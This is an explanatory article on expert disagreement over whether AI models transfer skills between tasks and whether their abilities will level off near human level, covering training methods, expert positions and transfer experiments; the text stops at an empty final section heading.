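# Do AI models learn transferable skills, and will their abilities stop at human level? What experts disagree about and what the evidence shows

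## What exactly do the experts disagree about?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies have turned such programs into general assistants that write software, solve competition mathematics and draft contracts, and researchers disagree about where this leads. Two of their disagreements are empirical. The first is whether training a model on one kind of task also makes it better at other kinds, which is called transfer, or whether developers must train each skill separately. The second is whether models' abilities will level off near those of human experts or go well past them. Chris Barber (2025) put both questions to a group of researchers in *Will Scaling Reasoning Models Like o3 and R1 Unlock Superhuman Reasoning?* Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, ask in *From AGI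 to ASI* whether progress will soon plateau near human level or continue to systems that exceed what whole organisations of people can do.

Much of the argument depends on what each writer means by words such as "general" and "human-level", and on details of how developers train models.

### How developers make a model

Developers begin with pretraining, which produces a base model. They collect web pages, academic papers and program code, cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct next token slightly more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released with all its training data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion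 tokens, and producing the base model took about 47 of the 56 days needed for the larger version. Late in that period, the developers added 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. A base model may therefore have seen many solved problems before developers try to teach it problem solving, which makes it harder to establish where a skill came from.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on worked examples containing a question, reasoning and an answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) defines the goal as maximising log π(r, a | q), the log-probability that the model π assigns to the reasoning r and the answer a given the question q. The model still learns by imitation, as in pretraining, but from a small, carefully chosen set of texts. A base model may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, but SFT trains it to answer.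 Many developers then add preference tuning, which shifts the model towards answers preferred by people or by a model trained to predict their preferences. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), all training after the base model used 45 billion tokens in the Olmo 3 family, less than one per cent of the number used in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without the worked example. The model produces several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check, the verifier, compares each answer with the known one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise, on average over attempts y at a problem x, as

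r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage, and β sets the price of drifting. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. If two attempts in eight are right, those two gain probability and the other six lose it. If all eight fail, nothing tells them apart, and the rewards carry no lesson.

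Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on these methods, that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program. RLVR matters for the ceiling question because nobody has to write the solutions. For this reason, Epoch AI argues in *The promise of reasoning models* that reinforcement learning has much more potential to reach superhuman performance than training on human-written text. Developers now spend heavily on it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports a short SFT stage followed by $2.6 million of reinforcement learning for the Pro version. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the entire training of their larger model cost $2.75 million at chip rental prices.

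### Transfer, near and far

Transfer is improvement on one task that comes from training on a different one. Suppose a student spends a year on algebra and then takes tests in geometry, contract law and chess, none of which she has studied. If she does better in geometry than she would have done without the algebra, her training has transferred. Every claim of transfer therefore compares performance with and without the training. Improvement in geometry would be near transfer, because lengths and angles are easy to express as equations. Improvement in contract law or chess would be far transfer, because any skills they share with algebra, such as keeping track of conditions and working through cases in order, are not obvious.

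Around 1900, educators who held the doctrine of "formal discipline" expected plenty of far transfer, because they believed that Latin and other hard subjects strengthened the mind as a whole. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000), a chapter in a review of research on human learning, describes how experiments by the psychologist Edward Thorndike and his colleagues cast doubt on this. It also describes a college student who practised repeating strings of digits for well over a year. He went from about seven digits to 70 or more by grouping them into running times he already knew (3591 became 3 minutes 59.1 seconds for a mile). When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about seven, so his tenfold improvement evidently did not transfer even to a very similar task.

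How people learn something also affects whether they can apply it to new problems. In another study from that chapter, some pupils memorised a rule for the area of a parallelogram, while others saw that a triangle cut from one side fits onto the other to make a rectangle. Both groups did well on ordinary parallelograms, so a test on the trained material would not have distinguished them. Only the pupils who had seen the structure could work with unfamiliar figures; those who had memorised the rule said they hadn't been taught that yet.

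Training can also do harm, which is called negative transfer. Luchins and Luchins, whose experiment the National Research Council reproduces, asked people to measure out water with three jars. One long recipe solved all five practice problems: fill the second jar, then pour off the first jar's measure once and the third jar's twice. People then had to measure out 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units. The recipe works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. On such problems, 74 per cent of the adults who had done the practice used the long recipe, compared with none of those who had not. The children's results were more mixed. Practice cut the share who found the direct route from 89 to 24 per cent, but it also cut the share who found no solution from 10 to 4 per cent. The algebra student would show negative transfer if she set up three equations for a geometry problem she could solve by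 looking at the figure.

Psychologists have argued for a century over whether far transfer happens at all. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes much of the confusion to loose comparisons. It distinguishes nine dimensions relevant to transfer and rejects any single figure for the size of the effect. By the same reasoning, two experiments do not contradict each other if mathematics training helps a model with code in one and fails to help with law in the other.

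One way to rule out recall is to test a model out-of-distribution, on cases that differ in kind from its training data, so that no close match could supply the answer. For the student, more algebra exercises with new numbers are in-distribution, because they come from the same source as her practice. The essay *Generality* describes a team that trained a model to find tumours in scans. The model did well on scans held back from the same collection but was useless on real patients, because it had learned to detect the rulers in the images. Outsiders can seldom run out-of-distribution tests properly on language models. As a speaker in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* points out, they would have to know what the developers trained the model on, and developers mostly do not publish it. Puzzle sets such as ARC-AGI are an attempt to get round this with tasks unlike anything in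 the training data.

### Many skills, transferred skills and new skills

Suppose the student is good at algebra, contract law and chess. We can't infer transfer from this, since she may have taken a course in each. A language model has in effect taken every course whose materials were on the web. It is therefore easy to show with a broad set of tests that a model has many skills, but this is weak evidence for anything further. People easily forget this, perhaps because, as *Generality* observes, we can often assume that a person who does one task well can also do another.

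To show that training one skill improved another, an experimenter needs two copies of the same model, one with extra training in mathematics, for example, and one without, and a test in another subject. Olmo 3 allows this kind of experiment to be done publicly. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) directly to the base model, training separate versions on mathematics, code and following instructions, and removed overlaps between these problems and the earlier training data.

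Learning a new skill quickly is a separate ability that a first-attempt score does not measure. The student might fail her first law test but, because she knows algebra, need one month of study where her classmates need six. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* makes a related criticism of the classic definition of transfer, calling it too narrow because researchers look for an old procedure in a new setting and record a failure when people do something else. In one such study, educated adults did not use their school arithmetic to compare prices in shops.

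Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) tend to combine these claims. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) quotes an early definition that requires both the ability to solve many kinds of complex problems and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. A system could have the first ability without the second.

### Whose level is "human level"?

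Claims about human level need to specify which humans, because writers variously mean the median person, a typical expert, the best individual, or the best team with tools and time. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. By that standard, the systems of October 2025 passed roughly half of a set of often simple tests, though they far outperformed people on some specific tasks. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes it, ranks systems against skilled adults: competent at the 50th percentile, expert at the 90th, virtuoso at the 99th, and superhuman above everyone. Burnell and colleagues prefer to compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This makes the 50th percentile a very different bar in the two schemes. To reach it in translation,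 a system would have to beat half of all skilled translators under "Levels of AGI", but under Burnell's scheme it would have to beat half of a population most of whom have never translated anything. Genewein and colleagues set the highest bar, reserving "superintelligence" for systems more capable than large organisations of people.

One result can be above some of these lines and below others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that in 2025 two AI systems solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, at gold-medal level. Suppose such a system solves five of the six problems in a year when one contestant solves all six. It does far better than the median adult, who would solve none, and very likely than a typical mathematician who has the same few hours and has not practised contest problems. It does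 worse than the best contestant, and worse than a team of mathematicians with computers and a month to spare. Journalists could reasonably call this result superhuman, better than most experts, or short of the best humans.

Tools make the comparison harder. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, with the same access to tools. They also want testers to assess the whole system, including its harness, the software that controls the model's inputs, memory and actions. They concede that the same model then counts as more intelligent in a better harness, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

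### How the two questions bear on each other

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a reliable way to check a model's answers. This exists for mathematics and programming but not for contract law, where whether a clause was well drafted may only become clear in court years later, or never. If skills transfer widely, this hardly matters, because a model that improves at proofs also improves at legal drafting, and developers can improve all of its abilities by training it in fields where answers are easy to check. If skills do not transfer, a model could be far better than any mathematician at proofs but worse than an ordinary solicitor at drafting contracts, and could stay that way until someone finds a way to grade legal work. Whether AI stops at human level would then have to be answered separately for each field.

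| | Abilities go well past the best people | Abilities level off near expert level |
|---|---|---|
| **Skills transfer widely** | Training on checkable problems lifts nearly everything, and one system comes to exceed people in most fields. | One system does sound expert work in most fields, including some in which it had little training, but seldom beats the best people. |
| **Each skill needs its own training** | Systems far exceed people where good verifiers exist and may remain below them elsewhere. | Systems hold a collection of separate skills, none far above its human models, and each new field takes new data and new effort. |

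Experts' positions differ by degree, and the cells can be hard to tell apart from outside. If developers learned to build verifiers cheaply for one field after another, progress without transfer could come to look much like progress with it. Much could also change even if AI abilities stopped near expert level. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend holds, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would take about $250,000 in six years, even with no gain in ability.

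Forecasts depend heavily on which side is right. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, argued that if language models cannot reason carefully in novel situations, then human-level AI within a few years is less plausible. It cited their failures at rearranging coloured blocks, especially in disguised versions of the task, as some of the best evidence that they cannot reason this way. Within months, its author added a note at the top saying that o1-preview, a new OpenAI model, did much better on both the plain and disguised versions, and that readers should shift significantly towards thinking that language models can reason in general.

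## Which experts hold which view, and who has changed their mind?

In January 2025, Barber asked researchers how widely the skills of reasoning models would apply as developers used more computing power on them. These models, such as OpenAI's o3, announced a month earlier, write out long reasoning before they answer. He offered three outcomes: (A) strong reasoning across most logical tasks, (B) some generalisation, perhaps with retraining for each domain, or (C) minimal generalisation. None of the thirteen people he quotes plainly chose C.

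Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, came closest to A. He thought it was wrong to predict minimal transfer because reasoning is a very general skill that planning, for instance, depends on. Ross Taylor, who led work on reasoning at Meta, expected general reasoning "fairly quickly", but thought models would generalise widely only if they became good verifiers across many domains. This might not involve much transfer, since developers could use such verifiers to train a model in each field separately.

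Most replies were closer to B. Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of the original GPT paper, expected "some generalization with domain specific retraining". Steve Newman, who co-founded Google Docs, guessed much the same for anything resembling current designs, but called it a trillion-dollar question. Shannon Sands of Nous Research saw at least some carry-over to logic puzzles and thought that less related tasks might need their own training. Xeophon, who writes under a pseudonym, found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote better and more creative stories than V3, the model it was built from, though this is one reader's judgment.

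Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, objected that everyone neglects to ask what developers are scaling. He expects less transfer the more they concentrate on a few domains such as coding, because the models become "ultra-specialized". Jacob Buckman, the founder of Manifest AI, expected transfer to grow from minimal to broad as developers add computing and data, but had no idea how broad it would be when either ran out. Branwen and Buckman could both be right, since developers can add a lot of data without adding much variety. Finbarr Timbers, formerly of DeepMind, saw "no evidence for general transfer" but still found it extremely plausible.

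Barber published two replies to a separate question about whether there is a ceiling on ability. Timbers saw no reason for reasoning models to level off around the best human experts, since nothing in RLVR sets a limit there. Buckman agreed that machines can surpass people through search, which means trying many options and keeping the ones that work, as chess programs did before deep learning. But a chess game takes little compute to simulate and has a clear result, unlike most real tasks. On those tasks, he wrote, a machine cannot improve faster per step of search than an expert can. For example, if it takes two years to find out whether a drug works, the machine also has to wait two years.

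Two answers to the main question are also relevant to whether AI abilities will stop at human level. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected superhuman performance in domains with explicit verifiers and more modest gains elsewhere. Pengfei Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University expected only "expert-level performance" in the same favourable case, where a model gets rich feedback.

Barber picked these thirteen people himself, and they are too few for the proportions to mean anything. Their replies are more useful as a list of positions that informed people held at the time. In his summary, Barber predicts that models will generalise wherever developers can construct verifiers, with a trend towards broad transfer later. Several of the replies are less confident than that.

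### Where better-known figures stand

The table places some better-known people on both questions, each by statements from the date shown.

| | Does training on some tasks help with others? | Will AI stop near human level? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ilya Sutskever**, co-founder of OpenAI, now at Safe Superintelligence (November 2025) | Poorly in present models | No, once researchers find a better way of learning |
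| **Dwarkesh Patel**, podcaster (December 2025) | Poorly in present models | No, but getting past it may take a decade or two |
| **Richard Sutton**, a founder of reinforcement learning (September 2025) | Poorly with present methods | No |
| **Yann LeCun**, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist (2025) | Not well enough in language models | No, but language models will not be what passes it |
| **Andrej Karpathy**, programmer and former OpenAI researcher (October and December 2025) | Not addressed | Not addressed; his remarks concern how useful coding agents are |
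| **Gary Marcus**, cognitive scientist (September 2026) | Doubtful; expects the best results where answers can be checked | Sets no limit, but expects many failures in open-ended work |
| **François Chollet**, creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles (September 2026) | Little from pretraining alone, more if the model adapts while it works | Expects AGI sooner than he used to |
| **Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor**, computer scientists at Princeton (April 2025) | Doubt that test scores carry over to real work | Close to it, for many tasks |
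| **Dario Amodei**, head of Anthropic (March 2025) | Expects one system to cover most disciplines | No |
| **Noam Brown**, researcher at OpenAI (November 2026) | Claims superiority only in some domains | Already past the best people in those |

Some experts doubt transfer without believing in a ceiling at human level. Sutskever, Patel, Sutton and LeCun all think that present models generalise badly but that AI will still go well past people.

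Sutskever explained why in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, where he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He pointed out that models do very well on hard tests, yet a coding model will fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. To explain this, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel thought the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem and then generate more. He also suspects that developers take inspiration for training tasks from the tests on which they want good scores, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

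Sutskever doesn't think evolution fully explains why people can learn from so little experience. He infers that they have a better way of learning than models do. LeCun has pointed out that people learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever replied that they start with excellent vision, which he thinks may come largely from evolution. But people also learn mathematics and programming better than models do, and evolution had no time to prepare them for those. Sutskever thinks machines can learn this way too, because brains do, though he allows that neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make it harder.

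He therefore expects a superintelligence to begin as an excellent learner that knows rather little, "a superintelligent 15-year-old" who can become a programmer or a doctor. He thinks a hundred times more scale would make a difference to present systems but would not transform them. If he is right, poor transfer is a fault in today's methods that researchers may eventually fix. It can delay superhuman AI but is no reason to think superhuman AI will never come.

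Patel expressed a similar view a month later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he was moderately bearish about the short term and "explosively bullish in the long term". He thinks AI companies' spending on separate training tasks for browsers, spreadsheets and the like suggests that their models generalise poorly. In his view, it may take another five to ten years before models can learn on the job as well as people do, but billions of copies could then pool what each has learned. A reader commented on the essay that this might happen sooner. Even if a model needed a thousand times more data than a person to learn a job, tens of thousands of copies collecting data could together learn it faster than a person would. The reader conceded that this works only for things one can practise many times, and so not for winning a war.

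Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that systems that imitate human text are the wrong foundation and that AI should learn from the consequences of its own actions, as animals do. LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence but other designs will. Their disagreement with the AI companies is about how to reach that level.

Amodei expects the companies' current approach to get there soon. Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the US government, which cites him, predicted that systems with abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this advice but is sceptical of the prediction. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. The prediction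 covers how good the systems will be and in how many fields, but not whether skills will transfer between those fields.

Brown's claim is about the present. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, he wrote that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". He works for the company that sells it, but he limits his claim to some domains, so the model's critics could agree with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who collects reactions to each new model, says Astra has very high intelligence but very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. At Every, a company of about thirty people that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested Astra switched back to it. But several mathematicians and scientists told Mowshowitz that it had helped them make progress on their hardest problems. This pattern resembles what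 Lambert had predicted in Barber's survey.

Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit representations of how an environment works. He posted *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) on the day the model came out and labelled the whole post very tentative. He called the model "pretty impressive" and felt vindicated, because it writes down explicit rules of this kind as it solves puzzles. He wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust this ability is, and he suspected that the model would do best "in verifiable domains". At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had made a bet about ten tasks, and as far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet managed any of them.

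Of the people in the table, Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to predicting a ceiling. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that in tasks such as forecasting world events, chance leaves little room to do much better than trained people. They attribute this limit to the tasks themselves, so it would apply even to a model that transferred its skills perfectly.

### Who has changed their mind?

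Chollet's changes of mind are the most informative, because he built a test of the ability in dispute. He defines intelligence as the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks rather than skill at known ones, and in 2019 he introduced the ARC puzzles to measure it. In 2024 he had a low opinion of language models, and said on Patel's podcast that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention away from other approaches.

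In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on these puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Earlier models had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 per cent. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

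He did not change his mind about pretraining. In a 2025 talk, which The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* summarises, he pointed out that GPT-4.5 solved only about 10 per cent of the original puzzles, although it was vastly larger than its predecessors. People solved over 95 per cent. The progress had come from systems that adapt to each problem as they work on it, but even o3, one of these systems, solved only 1 or 2 per cent of his second, harder set.

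His third set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In April 2026 the best models scored below 1 per cent, and Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Within five months, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96 per cent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person tested. Chollet then said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

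Chollet deserves credit for naming the evidence that would impress him before he saw it. His theory has held up better than his forecast dates. He always said that a system must adapt to new problems, and he says the newer systems do. His complaint that OpenAI delayed AGI is harder to defend, since the company made both o3 and Astra. Afifi-Sabet reprinted the complaint in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, and described Chollet's "steadfast belief" that language models bring AGI no closer. Chollet had brought his forecast forward a month earlier.

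An expert can also change their forecast for AGI without believing it has arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model". Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, disagreed, writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (quoted in TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

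Karpathy changed his mind faster. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts that in October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought it would take another decade to make them work. In December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin had been preparing a video on why experts' AGI forecasts were getting longer, partly because reasoning models did not seem to generalise as much as people had first hoped. Opinion had shifted by the time he published it.

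The progress that changed their minds is only weak evidence about transfer. Wiblin attributes the new agents to more computing power, more data and the companies' decision to make coding their first priority for RLVR. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on the obstacles sceptics had named, such as learning on the job. Models became much better at programming after companies trained them intensively on it, which even someone who believes skills don't transfer at all would expect. The episode is stronger evidence about the speed of progress, because people who thought useful agents had to wait for a fundamentally better learner were wrong, at least for code.

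Professional forecasters have had to revise their predictions in the same direction. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster looks back at predictions made that January. By early March, the prediction about time horizons (the length of software task that a model completes half the time) already looked clearly too conservative. Some months later, a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal seemed wrong too, although that case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

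Patel defends people who keep revising their definitions. He wrote in December 2025 that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that such work requires more than he had realised. The argument is reasonable, but it makes his position hard to test unless he also makes predictions. He did predict that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on getting models to learn on the job, and that their models would be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. In July 2026 Wiblin reckoned that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of that year. If Wiblin is right, the revenue will have arrived about four years early, without an obvious advance in the kind of learning that Patel thought mattered most.

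### A survey of 475 researchers

These people are all prominent and may not be typical of the field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 AI researchers about the prospects for AGI and published the results in March 2025. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. Voss says their reasons were diminishing returns from hardware and from high-quality data.

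The question behind this figure does not separate the positions in the table, though journalists often cite the figure as a sign that experts do not expect rapid progress. Sutskever, who founded a company to build superintelligence, could answer "unlikely" because he expects a new way of learning to be necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor could give the same answer because they doubt that any method would bring very large gains in many tasks. The question mentions neither transfer nor a ceiling, so nobody can tell how many of the 76 per cent share either view.

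Respondents may also have interpreted "current approaches" differently. In early 2025, some may have meant only pretraining on ever more text, which Chollet also thought insufficient, while others may have included reinforcement learning, which was then new at large scale. They answered before coding agents changed Karpathy's mind and puzzle results led Chollet to change his forecast.

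## Does training on one kind of problem improve performance on others?

Training on one kind of problem often improves performance on another when both call for similar steps. In most experiments, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on mathematics also improved programming, but it did little for questions about law, finance or medicine and sometimes made the answers worse. Models trained to copy worked solutions in mathematics lost other abilities, while models trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept them. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models, and part of the measured gain may come from models learning how to set out an answer.

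Researchers first measured transfer from pretraining. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text and then fine-tuned them on programs in Python. They asked how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from nothing, to predict Python equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted it with

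D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

where D_F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. They found α to be about 0.18 and β about 0.38, so a model with ten times as many weights got about 2.4 times as much out of its English pretraining. Ten times as much Python raised the figure only about 1.5 times. The formula applies where Python is scarce; with plenty of it, English pretraining could even hold small models back. This was good evidence that learning to predict one kind of text helps with another, but it leaves open whether a model that practises algebra gets better at contract law.

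### Two ways to test for transfer

The cheaper way to study this is to compare released models with the models their developers started from. Anyone can download both, run them on the same tests, and see whether scores rose outside the subjects used in training. Researchers can cover many real training recipes this way. But the recipes differ in their data, algorithms and starting points, so if a model trained on mathematics has improved at law, the cause could be the mathematics training or something else its developers did.

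In the second design, researchers train several copies of one model, each on a different subject, and test every copy on all the subjects. This can show which subject produced a gain, but it takes far more computing than comparing two copies, so they use small models and few training runs, and the result may hold only for the model they started with.

In both designs, better formatting can look like better reasoning. A base model may be able to produce the right answer but not put it where the grading program checks. Rewarding it for correct answers in any subject will teach it to put them there, which raises its scores on many unrelated tests. This counts as transfer by the usual definition, but it is not what people mean when they ask whether training on mathematics improves a model's reasoning about law.

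### Mathematics learned by reward and by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used both designs. They first tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and planning, and on everyday tasks that need little reasoning. To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index. For each group of tests g, they average the relative gains:

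ΔR_g = average of (score after − score before) / score before

The index for the group is then

TI_g = 100 · ΔR_g / ΔR_math

An index of 50 means that scores in that group rose half as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics. A negative index means that the group's scores fell.

Huan and colleagues ran their controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning (RL) and another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written to the same problems. They kept only solutions with the right final answer. The table gives the scores in per cent.

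| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL | Relative gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH500 (mixed mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 21% |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 9% |
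| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 1% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 14% |

The RL model's four mathematics gains average 176 per cent and its four everyday gains average 51.6 per cent, which gives an index of 29.3. The same calculation gives −41.2 for the SFT model, which improved nearly as much in mathematics but got worse on every everyday test.

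The index is fragile, however. CoQA alone accounts for about 88 per cent of the RL model's gain on everyday tasks, because the model's starting score on it was so low. Without CoQA, the index falls from 29.3 to about 4.6, which is positive but unimpressive. The index also divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain there inflates the result. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long deliberation, barely improved at mathematics and scored 741.5 for transfer to other reasoning tasks, far above anything else in the experiment. Its gain on those tasks came almost entirely from one planning test.

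The contrast between RL and SFT is better supported, since it appears in the raw scores. It also appears among the released models, where all nine SFT models got worse at everyday tasks and five of the six RL models improved. That comparison is biased in RL's favor, though, because seven of the nine SFT models started as assistants that could already follow instructions, and so could lose that ability, while all six RL models started as base models. One pair avoids this problem because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on the same broad set of questions. The everyday index was 38.9 for the RL model and −56.6 for the SFT model.

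### Why does imitation cost a model other abilities?

Huan and colleagues attribute the losses to drift from the original model. In RL, a model trains on text it wrote itself, so training mostly strengthens wordings that were already likely. SFT trains it to imitate another model's wording, which they argue disrupts much in the model that has nothing to do with mathematics.

They looked for drift in two places, starting with the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces from a text. They found the two directions in which these lists vary most and measured how far the average position moved during training. On mathematics problems it moved 8.5 units in the RL model and 19.2 in the SFT model. But on everyday tasks the two models moved almost equally far, 36.9 and 38.2 units, although one improved and the other got much worse. So the size of the internal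 drift can't fully explain the difference in performance.

Word choice fits the account better. Huan and colleagues checked which words in a trained model's answers the original model would have ranked differently. When they asked for a resignation email, they found 14 such words or word pieces in the RL model's answer and 158 in the SFT model's. Many of the 158 were typical of the worked solutions the SFT model had copied, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". It had learned to write out its deliberation and did so even in a short email.

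This suggests that some of the lost ability is still there. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented facts, so guessing would be right about half the time. The SFT model's score of 2.3 per cent probably means that it had stopped answering in the expected form, and a little more training might restore much of the score.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of reward and imitation either. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was fifty times higher in the SFT run than in the RL run. Researchers normally choose a higher rate for SFT, but the model might have forgotten less at a lower one. The two methods also differ in who wrote the training text, which may matter more than whether the model learns from a reward.

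### Where the gains stop

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about RL. They compared 18 released models with the same models before RL training, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, scores rose 2.87 percentage points in the subjects used for training and fell 3.19 points in other subjects.

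The results varied widely around these averages. One model gained 24 points outside its training subjects and another lost 28. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training subjects, with a median change of about −2.5 points, so the average loss is not just the result of a few large drops. But six of those twelve also got worse in the subjects they were trained on. Some of these training runs did not work very well, so those models had learned little that could transfer.

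Hu and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they grouped the results by subject. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 on knowledge-intensive questions. The researchers attribute this to the kind of reasoning each subject requires. Mathematics and programming proceed by definite steps, while a legal or financial question may require interpreting a long document and weighing conflicting evidence.

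They tried to measure this similarity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through 1,470 of the test problems, and GPT-4o labelled each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, carrying out, checking and so on. They then computed how much the mix of steps differed between subjects, on a scale where 0 means identical. Mathematics and code differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge-intensive questions by 0.29, and code and knowledge-intensive questions by 0.69. Their explanation predicts this order, but three comparisons are weak evidence, and counting types of step doesn't measure what a model has to know to carry them out.

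The controlled experiment used a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's written reasoning. Separate copies received RL on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere. Its programming improved and its law score hardly changed, but its finance score fell from 52.0 to 44.7 per cent. In a further run, the gap between mathematics and the other subjects widened as training continued.

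The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions did worse on tests of such questions than it had before, although its rewards rose by 71 per cent during training. It improved somewhat in mathematics, which Hu and colleagues take as a promising sign that looser reasoning includes the skills of stricter reasoning. They read too much into this improvement, because the copy got worse at the subject it was trained on, and more practice at answering questions of any kind would explain the result equally well.

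### Can both studies be right?

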